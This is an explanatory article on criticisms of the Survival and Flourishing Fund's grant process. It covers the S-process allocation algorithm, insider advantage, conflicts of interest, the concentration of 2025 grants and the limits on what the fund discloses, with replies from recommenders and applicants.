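# Criticisms of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmaking, and the replies

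## How the fund decides, and what critics object to

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a philanthropic organization that recommends grants to charities, research groups and some companies. It began making recommendations in 2019. Its stated mission is to support the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and most of the money goes to organizations that try to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The donors behind each round, whom SFF calls Funders, pay for the grants it recommends.

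Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, is SFF's sole Funder in 2025 and 2026. He and the companies Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the AI Safety Fund, a research fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. SFF had a second Funder in the second half of 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

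SFF's rounds have grown more than tenfold. The figures for 2019 to 2024 come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and those for 2025 from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Round | Total | SFF's estimate beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, fourth quarter | $2.01 million | $1–2 million |
| 2020, first half | $1.82 million | $0.8–1.5 million |
| 2020, second half | $3.63 million | $2.5–3 million |
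| 2021, first half | $9.76 million | $9–10 million |
| 2021, second half | $9.61 million | $8–12 million |
| 2022, first half | $8.06 million | $5–10 million |
| 2022, second half | $10 million | $8 million |
| 2023, first half | $21 million | $10 million |
| 2023, second half | $21.29 million | $9–21 million |
| 2024 | $19.86 million | $5–15 million |
| 2024, AI hardware safeguards | $4.1 million | $1–4 million |
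| 2025 | $34.92 million | $10–20 million |

Every round from the second half of 2022 onward exceeded the estimate. The total for late 2023 includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate process with its own evaluators, whose largest Funder was also Tallinn. The rounds in the table add up to about $146 million. Longterm Wiki's page *Survival and Flourishing Fund* puts the overall total since 2019 at over $152 million. Grants outside the rounds may explain part of the gap, since in 2024 SFF set up an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for applications.

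*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 organizations in that year's list by the work they do. The analysis appeared on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It estimates that about 86% of the money went to AI, 7% to biosecurity, and the rest to causes such as fertility, longevity and forecasting. The categories are rough because some grantees do several kinds of work, but even the lowest estimate for AI is $28.2 million. The author's impression is that SFF used to spread its money more widely, with more for reducing the risk of nuclear war, for example.

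### From application to grant

SFF calls its procedure the S-process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators called recommenders estimate numerically how much good each applicant would do with more money, and software turns those estimates into grant amounts. The recommenders and the Funder can rerun the calculation to see how the grants would change if the Funder trusted one recommender more and another less.

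The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, one of six recommenders in the second round of 2021, has described the process in detail. By his account, Tallinn first approached people he thought would do the job well. He then chose the final group using some randomness and a few rules of thumb, such as seeking a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning recommenders. In its vaguer guidance for 2026, SFF tells recommenders that it draws up a list of candidates with its Funders and invites people from it. It is unclear whether chance still plays a part.

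The 2021 recommenders first looked through the applications and declared their conflicts of interest, and the group then voted on those conflicts. A recommender with a conflict could not fund the organization and could join the discussion of it only to answer questions. Mowshowitz thought this restriction mattered less than one might expect, since the other recommenders could still fund the organization and often did.

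Each recommender then drew a curve for every applicant, using three settings: the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars that would be useful at all, and how sharply the curve between those two points bends. By default it does not bend. If the first dollar is worth *v* and the last useful dollar is number *m*, then after an organization has received *x* dollars, the next one is worth

*v* × (1 − *x*/*m*).

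By default, if an organization could use up to $1 million, a dollar at the $500,000 mark counts as doing half as much good as the first. This default also gives applicants a reason to ask for more. The list of applicants included an imaginary applicant called "hold", which stood for keeping the money for a later round.

The group held three long meetings and an optional fourth. They voted on which discussions would be most valuable, and to help them choose, the software highlighted where their numbers differed. Between meetings they read, researched and talked to applicants, and they kept revising their curves until the inputs locked late in the last meeting.

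To allocate the money, the software then gave each recommender a virtual budget and had them take turns assigning $1,000 to whichever applicant their own curves ranked highest at that moment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund described the same turn-taking in 2023, though without the $1,000 step. The software never compares one recommender's figures with another's, so a value is meaningful only relative to others on the same recommender's list. A recommender who multiplied every value by ten would not change the result.

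Each recommender's budget depends on curves the Funder draws for the recommenders, much like the curves they draw for applicants. In 2021 the recommender with the most influence directed about twice as much money as the one with the least, or three times as much counting money that recommenders sent back for future rounds. The Funder can adjust the results at the end. Tallinn could do this in 2025, but SFF announced only the final figures, without indicating whether he had changed any. A Funder may also ignore the S-process. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished, and the S-process later recommended $223,000.

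### What one supporter can do

To see how the turn-taking works, suppose that two recommenders, Anna and Ben, have $300,000 each. Only Anna values charity X, and she thinks it could use up to $200,000. Both think charity Y could use up to $300,000. Anna would rather give X the full $200,000 before giving anything to Y.

For the first 200 turns, Anna gives to X and Ben gives to Y, so each charity has $200,000. X has then reached its limit, so Anna joins Ben, and each gives another $50,000 to Y. Both charities now have as much money as anyone thought they could use, and $100,000 is left over.

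X needed only one supporter. The calculation did not include Ben's opinion of X, so the result is the same whether he thinks X is useless or harmful.

Anna's order of preference matters. Had she put Y first, she and Ben would have filled it together in 150 turns each, and she would have had only $150,000 left for X. Ben would also have had $150,000 left, but he would not have given any of it to X. Mowshowitz saw this happen in 2021. When several recommenders liked the same organization, whose other favourites got money often depended on who paid for it.

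The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately allows a single supporter to get a project funded. It says its S-process generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that everyone likes, and that the resulting list does not represent the group's average opinion. This lets an unusual project get money without first winning over a committee. However, when any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides, and that person may be wrong. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Mowshowitz generally dislikes vetoes and central planning, but he thought the S-process went to the opposite extreme, since it made it easy to fund a project that the group as a whole considered very harmful.

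Recommenders who thought a grant would be harmful relied mainly on persuading the others not to make it. In 2021 they took one another's worries seriously, and several organizations that at least one recommender had wanted to fund received nothing after others called them harmful. Mowshowitz proposed letting recommenders enter negative numbers, visible to everyone, and having the software first fund the organizations that most recommenders would fund if they controlled all the money.

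Dissent can also appear in the published list. The 2021 round started with a rule that let any recommender keep a grant off the public list without blocking the grant itself. The recommenders unanimously gave up that right, partly for transparency and partly because anyone who didn't use it would have seemed to endorse the grant. In more recent lists, SFF prints an asterisk for each recommender who publicly disowns a recommendation, and two entries had asterisks in 2025.

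### Changes by 2025

In 2025, SFF had twelve recommenders in three tracks: six in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track and three in the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track is for work against concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track is for uses of AI that help people with little power. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) already included both specialized tracks. Applicants could flag a proposal for either or both, but recommenders in any track could fund any eligible application, and they funded applications outside their own track so often that SFF called the distinctions less meaningful.

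Another addition, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, softens the single-supporter rule a little. It is a simulated thirteenth member whose curves average everyone else's, weighted so that each person has equal influence. Projects with broad, moderate support do better in that average than projects that one recommender loves and the other eleven value at nothing. The simulated member accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that the round recommended, or about a tenth, so individual recommenders still directed most of the money.

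In 2025, SFF also introduced Matching Pledges, in which the Funder promises to match gifts that other donors make to a grantee before a deadline, at a set rate and up to a limit. The grantee chooses the rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar. At $2 for each outside dollar, an organization with a $100,000 pledge has to raise $50,000 elsewhere to collect all of it. Applicants who accepted such terms got a boost from the algorithm, which counted the outside money they would have to raise. SFF's aims include widening the range of donors and making grantees less dependent on the S-process.

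### Speculation Grants and the 2026 round

An application normally needs a Speculation Grant before any recommender has to look at it. This is a smaller, faster grant from one of SFF's "Speculators", people whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen and given a budget. According to SFF, about 40 Speculators share roughly $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, designed the system with Oliver Habryka, who was also a recommender in 2021. Most organizations receive the money within a month of approval. If the S-process later recommends a larger sum, SFF pays the difference. If it recommends less, the grantee keeps the Speculation Grant but gets nothing more.

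Only a Speculation Grant guarantees that an application will be considered in the main evaluation. The main application form also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant, which a Speculator can approve until two weeks after the deadline. Recommenders can add an application that no Speculator has backed, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund says this is rare and that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. Recommenders have to skim each application that has a grant, but they need not evaluate it fully.

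SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Of this, $14 million to $28 million is for the Main Round, which keeps its three tracks. The rest is for three new theme rounds of $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare, and "human self-enhancement and empowerment", which covers research on technologies such as intelligence enhancement. Each theme round has its own recommenders with relevant expertise, but Tallinn again provides the money. SFF said the theme rounds were meant to diversify the organizations it funds and to reach work that earlier rounds may have passed over.

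SFF expected to announce the Main Round results in September 2026 and the theme round results by the end of November. Searches in early December found no Main Round results, but the latest indexed copies of SFF's site were from June, so the results may already have been published.

### The four criticisms

Critics say that the process favours insiders, because busy recommenders rely on the people and organizations they already know. They also object that SFF publishes the amounts it recommends but few of the reasons for them, and that grantees cannot predict what they will receive from one round to the next. They worry that nearly all the money comes from one donor, Tallinn, which leaves many organizations vulnerable if his fortune or priorities change.

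## What evaluators and applicants say about insider advantage

The most detailed complaint about insiders comes from Mowshowitz's December 2021 account of that year's round. He wrote that most of the $9.6 million went to organizations with explicit effective altruism (EA) branding in their application titles. SFF has no formal tie to EA, and by his account the person who runs it does not consider himself an effective altruist. Mowshowitz still thought the movement had largely captured the round. He wrote that EA reputations and relationships influenced the decisions, that the other recommenders mostly thought in EA terms, whether or not they used the label, and that only one of them shared many of his concerns.

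Mowshowitz compared EA with what it would need to be to achieve its aims, not with other kinds of charity, so his account does not show that SFF is more insular than an ordinary foundation.

Other critics focus on the rationalist community, a network centred in the San Francisco Bay Area and built around the website LessWrong. Mowshowitz is close to that community himself. He writes on LessWrong and has a close friend at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site. He also counted Lightcone among the EA-branded grantees, which shows how much the rationalist and EA communities overlap.

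### How familiarity helps an applicant

Mowshowitz listed ten things that would get an organization more money, whether or not he approved of them. One was to associate with insiders without having a clear conflict of interest. He gave three reasons why this works.

People who know insiders are more likely to hear about SFF and to learn what a strong application looks like. The publicity for that same 2021 round is some evidence of this. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, said that SFF had a relatively high acceptance rate and encouraged anyone with a related project to apply. Its author, who had been involved in SFF's process before, knew of no proper write-up of the S-process when a reader asked for one, and summarized it from memory.

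Mowshowitz described the process publicly partly because he thought obscurity favours insiders. He also thought recommenders should seek out people who had never heard of SFF. He brought in one applicant himself, Emergent Ventures India, a grant programme associated with the economist Tyler Cowen that had no standing in EA circles.

The recommenders were also short of time. They investigated only some of the applicants, and usually one person did the work in a few hours. According to Mowshowitz, several organizations received six- or seven-figure grants based on remarkably little. Recommenders relied on impressions they already had, or on the opinions of people they trusted. They had no such impressions of applicants they didn't know, and lacked the time to form them.

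The last reason is trust. Applicants with credible EA labels got the benefit of the doubt because recommenders expected them to know the community's norms and avoid anything alarming. A single vague sentence doubting an applicant's competence could badly hurt their chances. To Mowshowitz, much of the support for the research organization Ought seemed to come from knowing the people there.

However, familiarity can be good evidence. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) advises donors to give where they have local knowledge, since they can then support good work that others find hard to judge. A recommender who has watched someone work for years knows things that no application form contains. This is unfair to an equally good applicant whom no recommender knows.

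Under SFF's single-supporter rule, an applicant with one confident friend on the panel may need nobody else's support, but an outsider also has to win over only one person.

### Why asking for more pays

Insiders could also benefit from knowing how the software treated large requests. Suppose a recommender values two applicants' first dollars equally and uses the default straight line for both, ending at the sum each requested. The recommender stops funding when the next dollar is worth half as much as the first.

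Each applicant reaches that point halfway to its request. The one that asked for $1 million gets $500,000, and the one that asked for $100,000 gets $50,000. More generally, if funding stops when the next dollar is worth a fraction *c* of the first, the grant is (1 − *c*) times the request. To get the full $100,000 in this example, the smaller applicant would have to persuade the recommender that it could use $200,000.

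The recommender decided where the curve ended, so an applicant needed a believable plan for the extra money. Recommenders could also change the curve's shape to protect a modest request, but Mowshowitz thought they corrected for only part of the problem. He later regretted giving too little to the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group, and blamed the default curves and the institute's reasonable request.

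Publishing this advice made it available to outsiders, but it also encouraged people to game the process. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) writes that when he returned as a recommender, he saw many applicants asking for far more than they had ever spent. By then SFF had changed the tool so that recommenders could build a curve from several straight pieces. They could give the first $100,000 a very high priority and anything beyond it almost none, whatever the applicant had requested.

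Mowshowitz also went through the applications to adjust for the size of each request, and an aggressive request backfired with at least one recommender. He guessed that asking for more still helped applicants, though less than it had in 2021.

### Whether recommenders have more time now

The time pressure was worse in 2024, when Mowshowitz had well over 100 charities to evaluate, several times as many as in 2021, and no more time to do it. About $1 million depended on his decisions alone. He read most applications once and looked selectively at the linked documents. Even a promising applicant usually got no more than a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes and a similar amount of other attention. He used Anthropic's AI model Claude, but it was of limited help.

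He was most confident in a project when someone he trusted was working on it or vouching for it, or when he could verify a major accomplishment. He answered "Oh, hell yes" to the rhetorical question of whether this creates an insider-versus-outsider problem. He tried to correct for it but doubted he had done enough, and he apologized to good projects he might have funded with more time.

Growing competition for the money had also put unfamiliar applicants at a greater disadvantage. In 2021 an applicant mostly had to convince someone that it was better than nothing. By 2024 Mowshowitz could not fund everything he considered excellent, so he spent little further time on organizations that did not quickly stand out.

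Time was still short in 2025. Mowshowitz called the process "highly time constrained" and wrote that he had worked well beyond the required hours in both years. He still could not seriously investigate every exciting application, and relied heavily on rules of thumb. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund says it requires recommenders only to skim each eligible application because their time is limited.

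In 2021 Mowshowitz proposed paying assistants to investigate every applicant before the recommenders started, put the information into a consistent form and check the recommenders' notes for mistakes. He worried that this might favour whatever the assistants found easy to assess, but thought the extra depth would be worth it. SFF does not mention such assistants in its 2026 guidance.

SFF added the Speculation Grant requirement, which Mowshowitz considers a strong filter for quality. It spares recommenders many weak applications, but an unfamiliar project now usually has to persuade one of the Speculators first, whom SFF describes as "trusted individuals".

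### Good faith and recusal

Mowshowitz had only praise for his colleagues' efforts, given the EA assumptions most of them worked from, and did not accuse them of favouritism. He said that everyone tried to cooperate instead of manoeuvring for their preferred grantees. His account is a good reply to a charge of corruption, but it does less to answer his main complaint, because an honest person in a hurry will also rely on familiar names.

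SFF's formal safeguard is recusal for conflicts of interest. In 2021 the group decided that Mowshowitz had a conflict with Lightcone. He believes this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money, since he would otherwise have funded it, though on reflection he agreed with the decision. A very close tie can therefore hurt an applicant, and the most useful contact is a recommender who knows and trusts the applicant but isn't close enough to need recusal.

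The 2025 round offers a partial test. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sat on the Main Track. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Mowshowitz sat on the Freedom Track. By then he was also on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, Lightcone's former parent organization, and he still described himself as conflicted about Lightcone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended these amounts:

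| Source of recommendation | MIRI | Lightcone |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $46,000 | $1,245,000 |
| Freedom Track | $1,561,000 | $26,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $0 | $40,000 |
| Total | $1,607,000 | $1,311,000 |

In both cases, the track that included people with ties to the organization gave it little, and another track gave it a lot. One would expect this if recusal worked, but SFF's list does not show recusals, and four other people on the Main Track could have funded MIRI. Their low figure does not necessarily mean that they thought poorly of MIRI. Recommenders take turns, so once the Freedom Track had met most of MIRI's needs, the other recommenders would have seen less value in giving it another dollar.

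MIRI received the third-largest recommendation in the round even though two of its leaders were on the panel, although $1,392,000 of the total was a Matching Pledge. Direct self-dealing cannot explain most of the recommendation, because 97% of it came from a track on which neither Bourgon nor Soares sat.

The case is much less informative about familiarity. MIRI was founded in 2000 and is among the best-known organizations in AI safety, so most people qualified to evaluate it would already have an opinion. In 2024 Mowshowitz wrote that he was confident its staff deserved support, but that its needs exceeded his budget and other donors could easily understand its case for funding. SFF does not publish how much each of the three Freedom Track recommenders gave MIRI in 2025. Even if it did, separating MIRI's merits from its reputation would require a comparison with equally good applicants whom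 the recommenders did not know.

Ties can also extend beyond an organization's own grant. The Main Track recommended $251,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, which was to receive half of its $593,000 total through MIRI. It is unclear whether Bourgon and Soares stepped aside from that decision.

One suspicion about conflicts of interest rests partly on a forum post's mistaken claim that SFF was advised by the board of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university researchers. A BERI board member replied that he had never taken part in SFF's operations or evaluations, and that doing so would be a major conflict of interest because BERI receives a lot of money through SFF's rounds. The writer then amended the post.

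But the mistake was easy to make. Critch was then on BERI's board and was one of SFF's two listed advisers, and the other adviser had left BERI's board earlier that year. BERI still appears often in SFF's lists. In 2025 it was the receiving charity for three projects, with recommendations totalling $1.23 million.

### New recommenders and separate tracks

Changing the recommenders should keep any one group of friends from controlling the money year after year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells rejected applicants that they can expect different evaluators, possibly with different opinions, if they apply again. Three of the six recommenders it named in 2024 (Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman) returned in 2025, all on the same specialized tracks. None of the three named Main Track recommenders from 2024 was among the four named in 2025. Overall turnover can't be measured because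 several recommenders in each round remained anonymous.

New recommenders may still come from the same circles as earlier ones. The named Main Track recommenders in 2024 included Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist blogger, and Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the EA careers organization 80,000 Hours. For its 2026 rounds, SFF widened its search by publicly asking for suggestions of recommenders with expertise in fields such as climate change and animal welfare, but it made the request on LessWrong, a rationalist forum.

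The Fairness and Freedom Tracks bring in evaluators with particular values. According to SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026), SFF created them to support values that have become associated with the political left or right and that a bipartisan consensus may therefore neglect. They were not created to answer complaints about insiders. Separate tracks can weaken discussion between recommenders. In 2024, Mowshowitz could compare notes with only two others, which made it harder to divide up the work.

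The tracks had mixed effects in 2025. Three projects that the other recommenders had passed over received a total of $506,000 from the Fairness Track: the AI & Democracy Foundation, a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University, and a collaboration between BERI and a cybersecurity centre. But the track's recommendations came to only $1.8 million, about 5% of the round. The Freedom Track directed $13.99 million, and its two largest recommendations went to established AI safety organizations, MIRI and the research and training programme PIBBSS.

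Knowing Tallinn personally should matter less than it would if he chose every grant himself. Mowshowitz says Tallinn created SFF largely so that he could credibly tell people his donations were out of his hands, and wouldn't have to wonder whether people who talked to him were trying to raise money. However, Tallinn still chooses the recommenders with SFF and can adjust the results.

### A rejected applicant's criticism

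Neither Habryka nor Critch appears to have published a description of the process comparable to Mowshowitz's, and few rejected applicants have given detailed public accounts. One who did is the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that SFF declined to fund. In June 2025, after the group had run out of money, he wrote that SFF had passed on anonymous comments from recommenders and allowed one round of follow-up questions. One recommender admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Another said that more excellent US policy organizations had applied than there was money to fund.

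The first comment is direct evidence that a recommender relied on other people's impressions when judging an unfamiliar field. Those people may have been right about the group, but an applicant could not know whom the recommender had asked or what they had said.

He also argued that AI safety grantmakers have too little experience outside EA. He checked LinkedIn profiles and official biographies for staff at SFF and four other funders. A few had worked at ordinary charities, including one person with a decade in fundraising, but he found nobody who had made grants at a mainstream foundation. He himself had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties, where independent judges scored applications against published criteria. He wanted AI safety funders to hire people with such experience and adopt written scoring, so that decisions would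 depend less on personal comfort with an applicant.

He sent all five funders an advance copy and said their corrections did not change his main point. A manager at another fund told him that no functional fund uses formal criteria, which his own examples contradict. One commenter agreed that EA funders were a poor match for political work. SFF does not seem to have replied publicly.

His survey applies less well to SFF than to the other four funders, because recommenders rather than staff make most of SFF's judgments, and many of the recommenders change each year. Some are anonymous, so outsiders cannot fully check their experience.

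## What the published grant lists show, and what they leave out

Evaluators and applicants can describe only the parts of the process they saw. SFF's grant lists let anyone check one part of the complaint about insiders, the claim that a small circle in the San Francisco Bay Area gets much of the money.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 88 entries. These were the ten largest:

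| Organization | Main work | Recommended | Of which Matching Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts of AI progress | $2,035,000 | $500,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | Polling and policy advocacy | $1,635,000 | none |
| MIRI | Warnings about advanced AI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| SecureDNA | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | $1,500,000 | none |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | LessWrong and an event venue | $1,311,000 | $500,000 |
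| Palisade Research | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Policy research | $1,022,000 | $22,000 |
| PIBBSS | AI safety research and training | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |
| FAR AI | Technical AI safety research | $919,000 | $719,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Support for journalists | $783,000 | $200,000 |

The ten add up to $12.96 million, or 38% of the total. If all entries were the same size, ten would make up 11%. The median recommendation was about $240,000, and the smaller half of the recommendations totaled $5.2 million, or 15%. The money was clearly concentrated in the largest recommendations, though some of that is to be expected when applicants range from large institutes to single researchers.

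### How much went to the Bay Area

SFF's list gives no addresses, so counting grantees by location requires outside knowledge. At least five of the ten have their main offices in the Bay Area, all in Berkeley: the AI Futures Project, MIRI, Lightcone, Palisade and FAR AI. Their recommendations total $7.0 million, or 20% of the round. The Bay Area's total share is higher, because some smaller grantees are also in Berkeley, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had a recommendation of $548,000.

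But $4.0 million of that $7.0 million was in Matching Pledges, which the organizations could collect only by raising money elsewhere. FAR AI had chosen a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it needed almost $2.9 million from other donors to collect its full $719,000. Without any of the pledges in SFF's table, the five organizations' share falls from 20% to about 12%, and the share of the ten largest falls from 38% to 30%. The five organizations' deadlines for raising the matching money ranged from December 31, 2025 to September 30, 2026, and the list does not show how much they collected.

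An address is also only a rough guide to who belongs to the rationalist community. Lightcone was the receiving charity for four other entries, worth $1.2 million: the watchdog project AI Lab Watch, a project called Missing Measures, and the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. A receiving charity often just handles the money for a project that has no charitable status, so these sums do not belong to Lightcone. But the choice of charity suggests a tie that an address would not show.

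SFF also funds groups far from California. In 2025 these included the ILINA Program in Nairobi ($369,000), the Singapore AI Safety Hub ($336,000), the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group in Prague ($706,000), the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva ($400,000), and two groups in Oxford, the Oxford China Policy Lab ($719,000) and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative ($311,000). The six amounts total $2.84 million, which is 8% of the round and about 40% of what SFF recommended for the five Berkeley organizations. ILINA and the Oxford China Policy Lab receive their money through BERI, the charity in Berkeley.

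### Who directed the money

The three Fairness Track recommenders directed $1.8 million, or about $600,000 each. Main Track recommenders averaged $2.5 million, and Freedom Track recommenders averaged $4.7 million, nearly eight times the Fairness figure. SFF had expected the two specialized tracks to be the same size, at $2 million to $4 million each. The Freedom Track total was more than three times the top of that range, and the Fairness Track total was below the bottom.

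There are at least two possible explanations. Tallinn may have trusted the Fairness recommenders with less money, or they may have found fewer applications they wanted to fund. SFF doesn't publish his curves for the recommenders or their curves for the applicants, so outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right.

The flags that applicants chose give a different impression. Applications flagged for fairness, alone or together with freedom, received $14.31 million, or 42% of the total. But applicants could tick both boxes, and most of this money went to those who did. Applications flagged for fairness alone received $3.6 million. I put more weight on the recommenders' figures because they show who had the power to spend.

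The 2025 pattern may not last. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's running list of grants already has an entry for 2026, with $4,000 and $26,000 for a conference on applied category theory, a branch of mathematics. The fund named only Tallinn as Funder when it announced the round, but the entry lists both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as the source. So Tallinn does not seem to be the only donor in 2026, though the entry is too small to show whether the money has become less concentrated.

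### Why a list of winners cannot show bias

Suppose that Bay Area groups received 20% of the money. Whether SFF favoured them depends on their share of the total amount requested. If they requested 20% of it, they did as well as other applicants on average. If they requested 10%, they did much better, and if they requested 30%, they did worse.

More precisely, let *s* be a group's share of the money recommended and *a* its share of the money requested. For each dollar requested, its success relative to everyone else is

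[*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*a* / (1 − *a*)].

If *s* is 20%, the result is 2.25 when *a* is 10%, 1 when *a* is 20%, and about 0.58 when *a* is 30%. The same list of winners could therefore have come from a process that strongly favours the Bay Area or from one that disfavours it.

The 2025 announcement does not include the number of applications, the total requested or any figures on rejected applicants. SFF has a good reason not to name people it turned down, but it could publish totals by region, or by whether an applicant had received SFF money before.

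Even those totals wouldn't settle the question. One group might succeed more often because its applications are better, and another might look fairly treated only because most of its members had heard that SFF was for insiders and never applied. Some selection also happens before the recommenders start. Of the 88 entries in the 2025 list, 82 show a Speculation Grant, so a Speculator had already approved almost every winner. If the Speculators relied too much on familiar names, the recommenders could judge every application they saw fairly and still produce a biased list.

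SFF does reveal some near misses. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone, using the curves the recommenders had already drawn. Most of the would-be recipients had also received money in the round, but a few had not, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, which would have received $360,000 of the first $5 million.

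The amounts listed for the five Berkeley organizations total $340,000, or 7% of that $5 million, compared with 20% of the actual round. The recommenders may have valued a wider range of groups than the round's results suggest. They may instead have already given the five most of what they thought those organizations could use, which would also fit with having favoured them. Near misses are the rejected applicants the recommenders liked best, so they provide little information about an unfamiliar group whose application nobody read closely.

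### What SFF discloses about each grant

For each 2025 recommendation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the amount, the contribution of each track, any Speculation Grant or Matching Pledge, and the charity that will receive the money. It also lists each grant's purpose, but in all 88 entries this is "general support", sometimes followed by the name of a project or researcher. The list doesn't include reasons for the grants.

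This matters most where the recommenders disagreed. At least two of the twelve publicly disowned the $667,000 recommended for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company. Readers can't find out who objected, what they objected to, or how supporters of the recommendation replied. The other disowned recommendation was $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology.

Three of the twelve recommenders are anonymous, two on the Main Track and one on the Freedom Track. This is an improvement on the second round of 2021, when only three of the six recommenders (Mowshowitz, Habryka and the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes) let SFF publish their names. Anonymity probably makes it easier to recruit people who don't want applicants to lobby them or hold a grudge. But the three Freedom Track recommenders decided how to spend 41% of the money in 2025, and the public knows the names of only two.

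SFF lets its recommenders publish their own numbers, both early and final versions, if they protect anonymous colleagues' identities and applicants' privacy. In practice, this leaves the explaining to volunteers such as Mowshowitz.

In an old EA Forum exchange, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a manager of another fund describes its published write-ups of individual grants. The fund appears to be the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes mostly small grants with many donors' money. If a manager with a possible conflict had cast a vote that affected a decision, the write-up described the conflict. Sometimes a manager with less of a conflict added a separate assessment, as happened when one write-up's main author had a tie to the recipient. SFF's list has nothing comparable and does not show recusals. The exchange is evidence that a fund can publish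 its reasons and its conflicts together, though it describes past practice and may not match what the fund does now.

Lightcone Commons, a newer funding platform run by Lightcone Infrastructure, builds on technology that Lightcone helped develop for the S-process. Donors can read every application and almost all the evaluations before committing any money, and can also see records of the evaluators' debates. This solves the problem for someone deciding whom to trust with a large gift, but does much less for rejected applicants and outside critics, who may not have access to those records.

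### The case against publishing reasons

In his 2021 account, Mowshowitz explained the risks of publishing his opinions of the applicants before he gave them. He worried that other donors would copy his verdicts, or skip their own investigations because he had already done one. He expected to make embarrassing mistakes. He also warned that arguments about who deserves large sums turn political quickly, and that even a civil discussion could take up unlimited time.

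His last concern was that applicants who know how a grantmaker decides can fake whatever that person is looking for. He added that this makes a grantmaker wonder whether people are being sincere, and he thought it must be especially unpleasant for someone like Tallinn.

These worries affected what he published. He found a number of AI safety groups hard to tell apart and doubted that their papers would achieve anything, but he didn't name them. He had spent too little time on them to be sure, and a mistaken criticism might have spread to other funders. He also avoided linking to organizations he considered harmful, because attention helps them. One reader replied that this kept everyone else from learning about his doubts. Even unusually candid people are therefore likely to be selective in what they voluntarily disclose.

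The worry about copied verdicts is a weaker argument for SFF's present practice than it first appears. SFF already publishes its verdicts as dollar amounts, and it issues its list of further opportunities so that other donors will act on it. A donor who sees that SFF recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA can copy the decision but can't check the reasoning. Publishing reasons might make copying more tempting, but it would also let a donor notice when SFF's reasons don't apply.

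Gaming and political fights seem to me the better objections. Both apply most strongly to detailed criticism of rejected applicants. A short explanation of why a recommender supported a successful applicant would be less risky, although applicants would still learn which arguments work.

### What happened when Mowshowitz published his

Mowshowitz's post led to two public disputes with organizations funded in the 2021 round. One was with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which looks for practical ways to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

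The recommenders had doubts about how ALLFED estimated the chance of nuclear war. Mowshowitz wrote that ALLFED had averaged a range of estimates and then failed to adjust them for the passage of time. Each year without a war is some evidence that the risk was low all along, so the estimate for later years should fall. People were most bothered that ALLFED had not fixed this after someone pointed it out. Mowshowitz thought the project was clearly worth funding anyway, but that the concern probably cost it money.

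ALLFED replied in the comments that it had not made a mistake. Its figure came from a study of how a false alarm could lead one side to launch its missiles. The study already accounted for the decades in which this hadn't happened, so adjusting the figure again would count the same evidence twice.

Another commenter thought the two sides were talking past each other, because the criticism concerned years that had not happened yet. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk of nuclear war is 20% a year, and a 50% chance that it is only 1%. The best estimate for next year is the average, 10.5%. If one applies 10.5% to each of the next ten years, the chance of at least one war is

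1 − (1 − 0.105)¹⁰ ≈ 67%.

But the true risk is either high throughout or low throughout, so one should work out the two cases separately and then average them:

½ × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) + ½ × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 49%.

The first method gives too high a figure because it leaves out what one would learn by surviving the early years. The commenter added that the correction matters much less when the annual risk is small.

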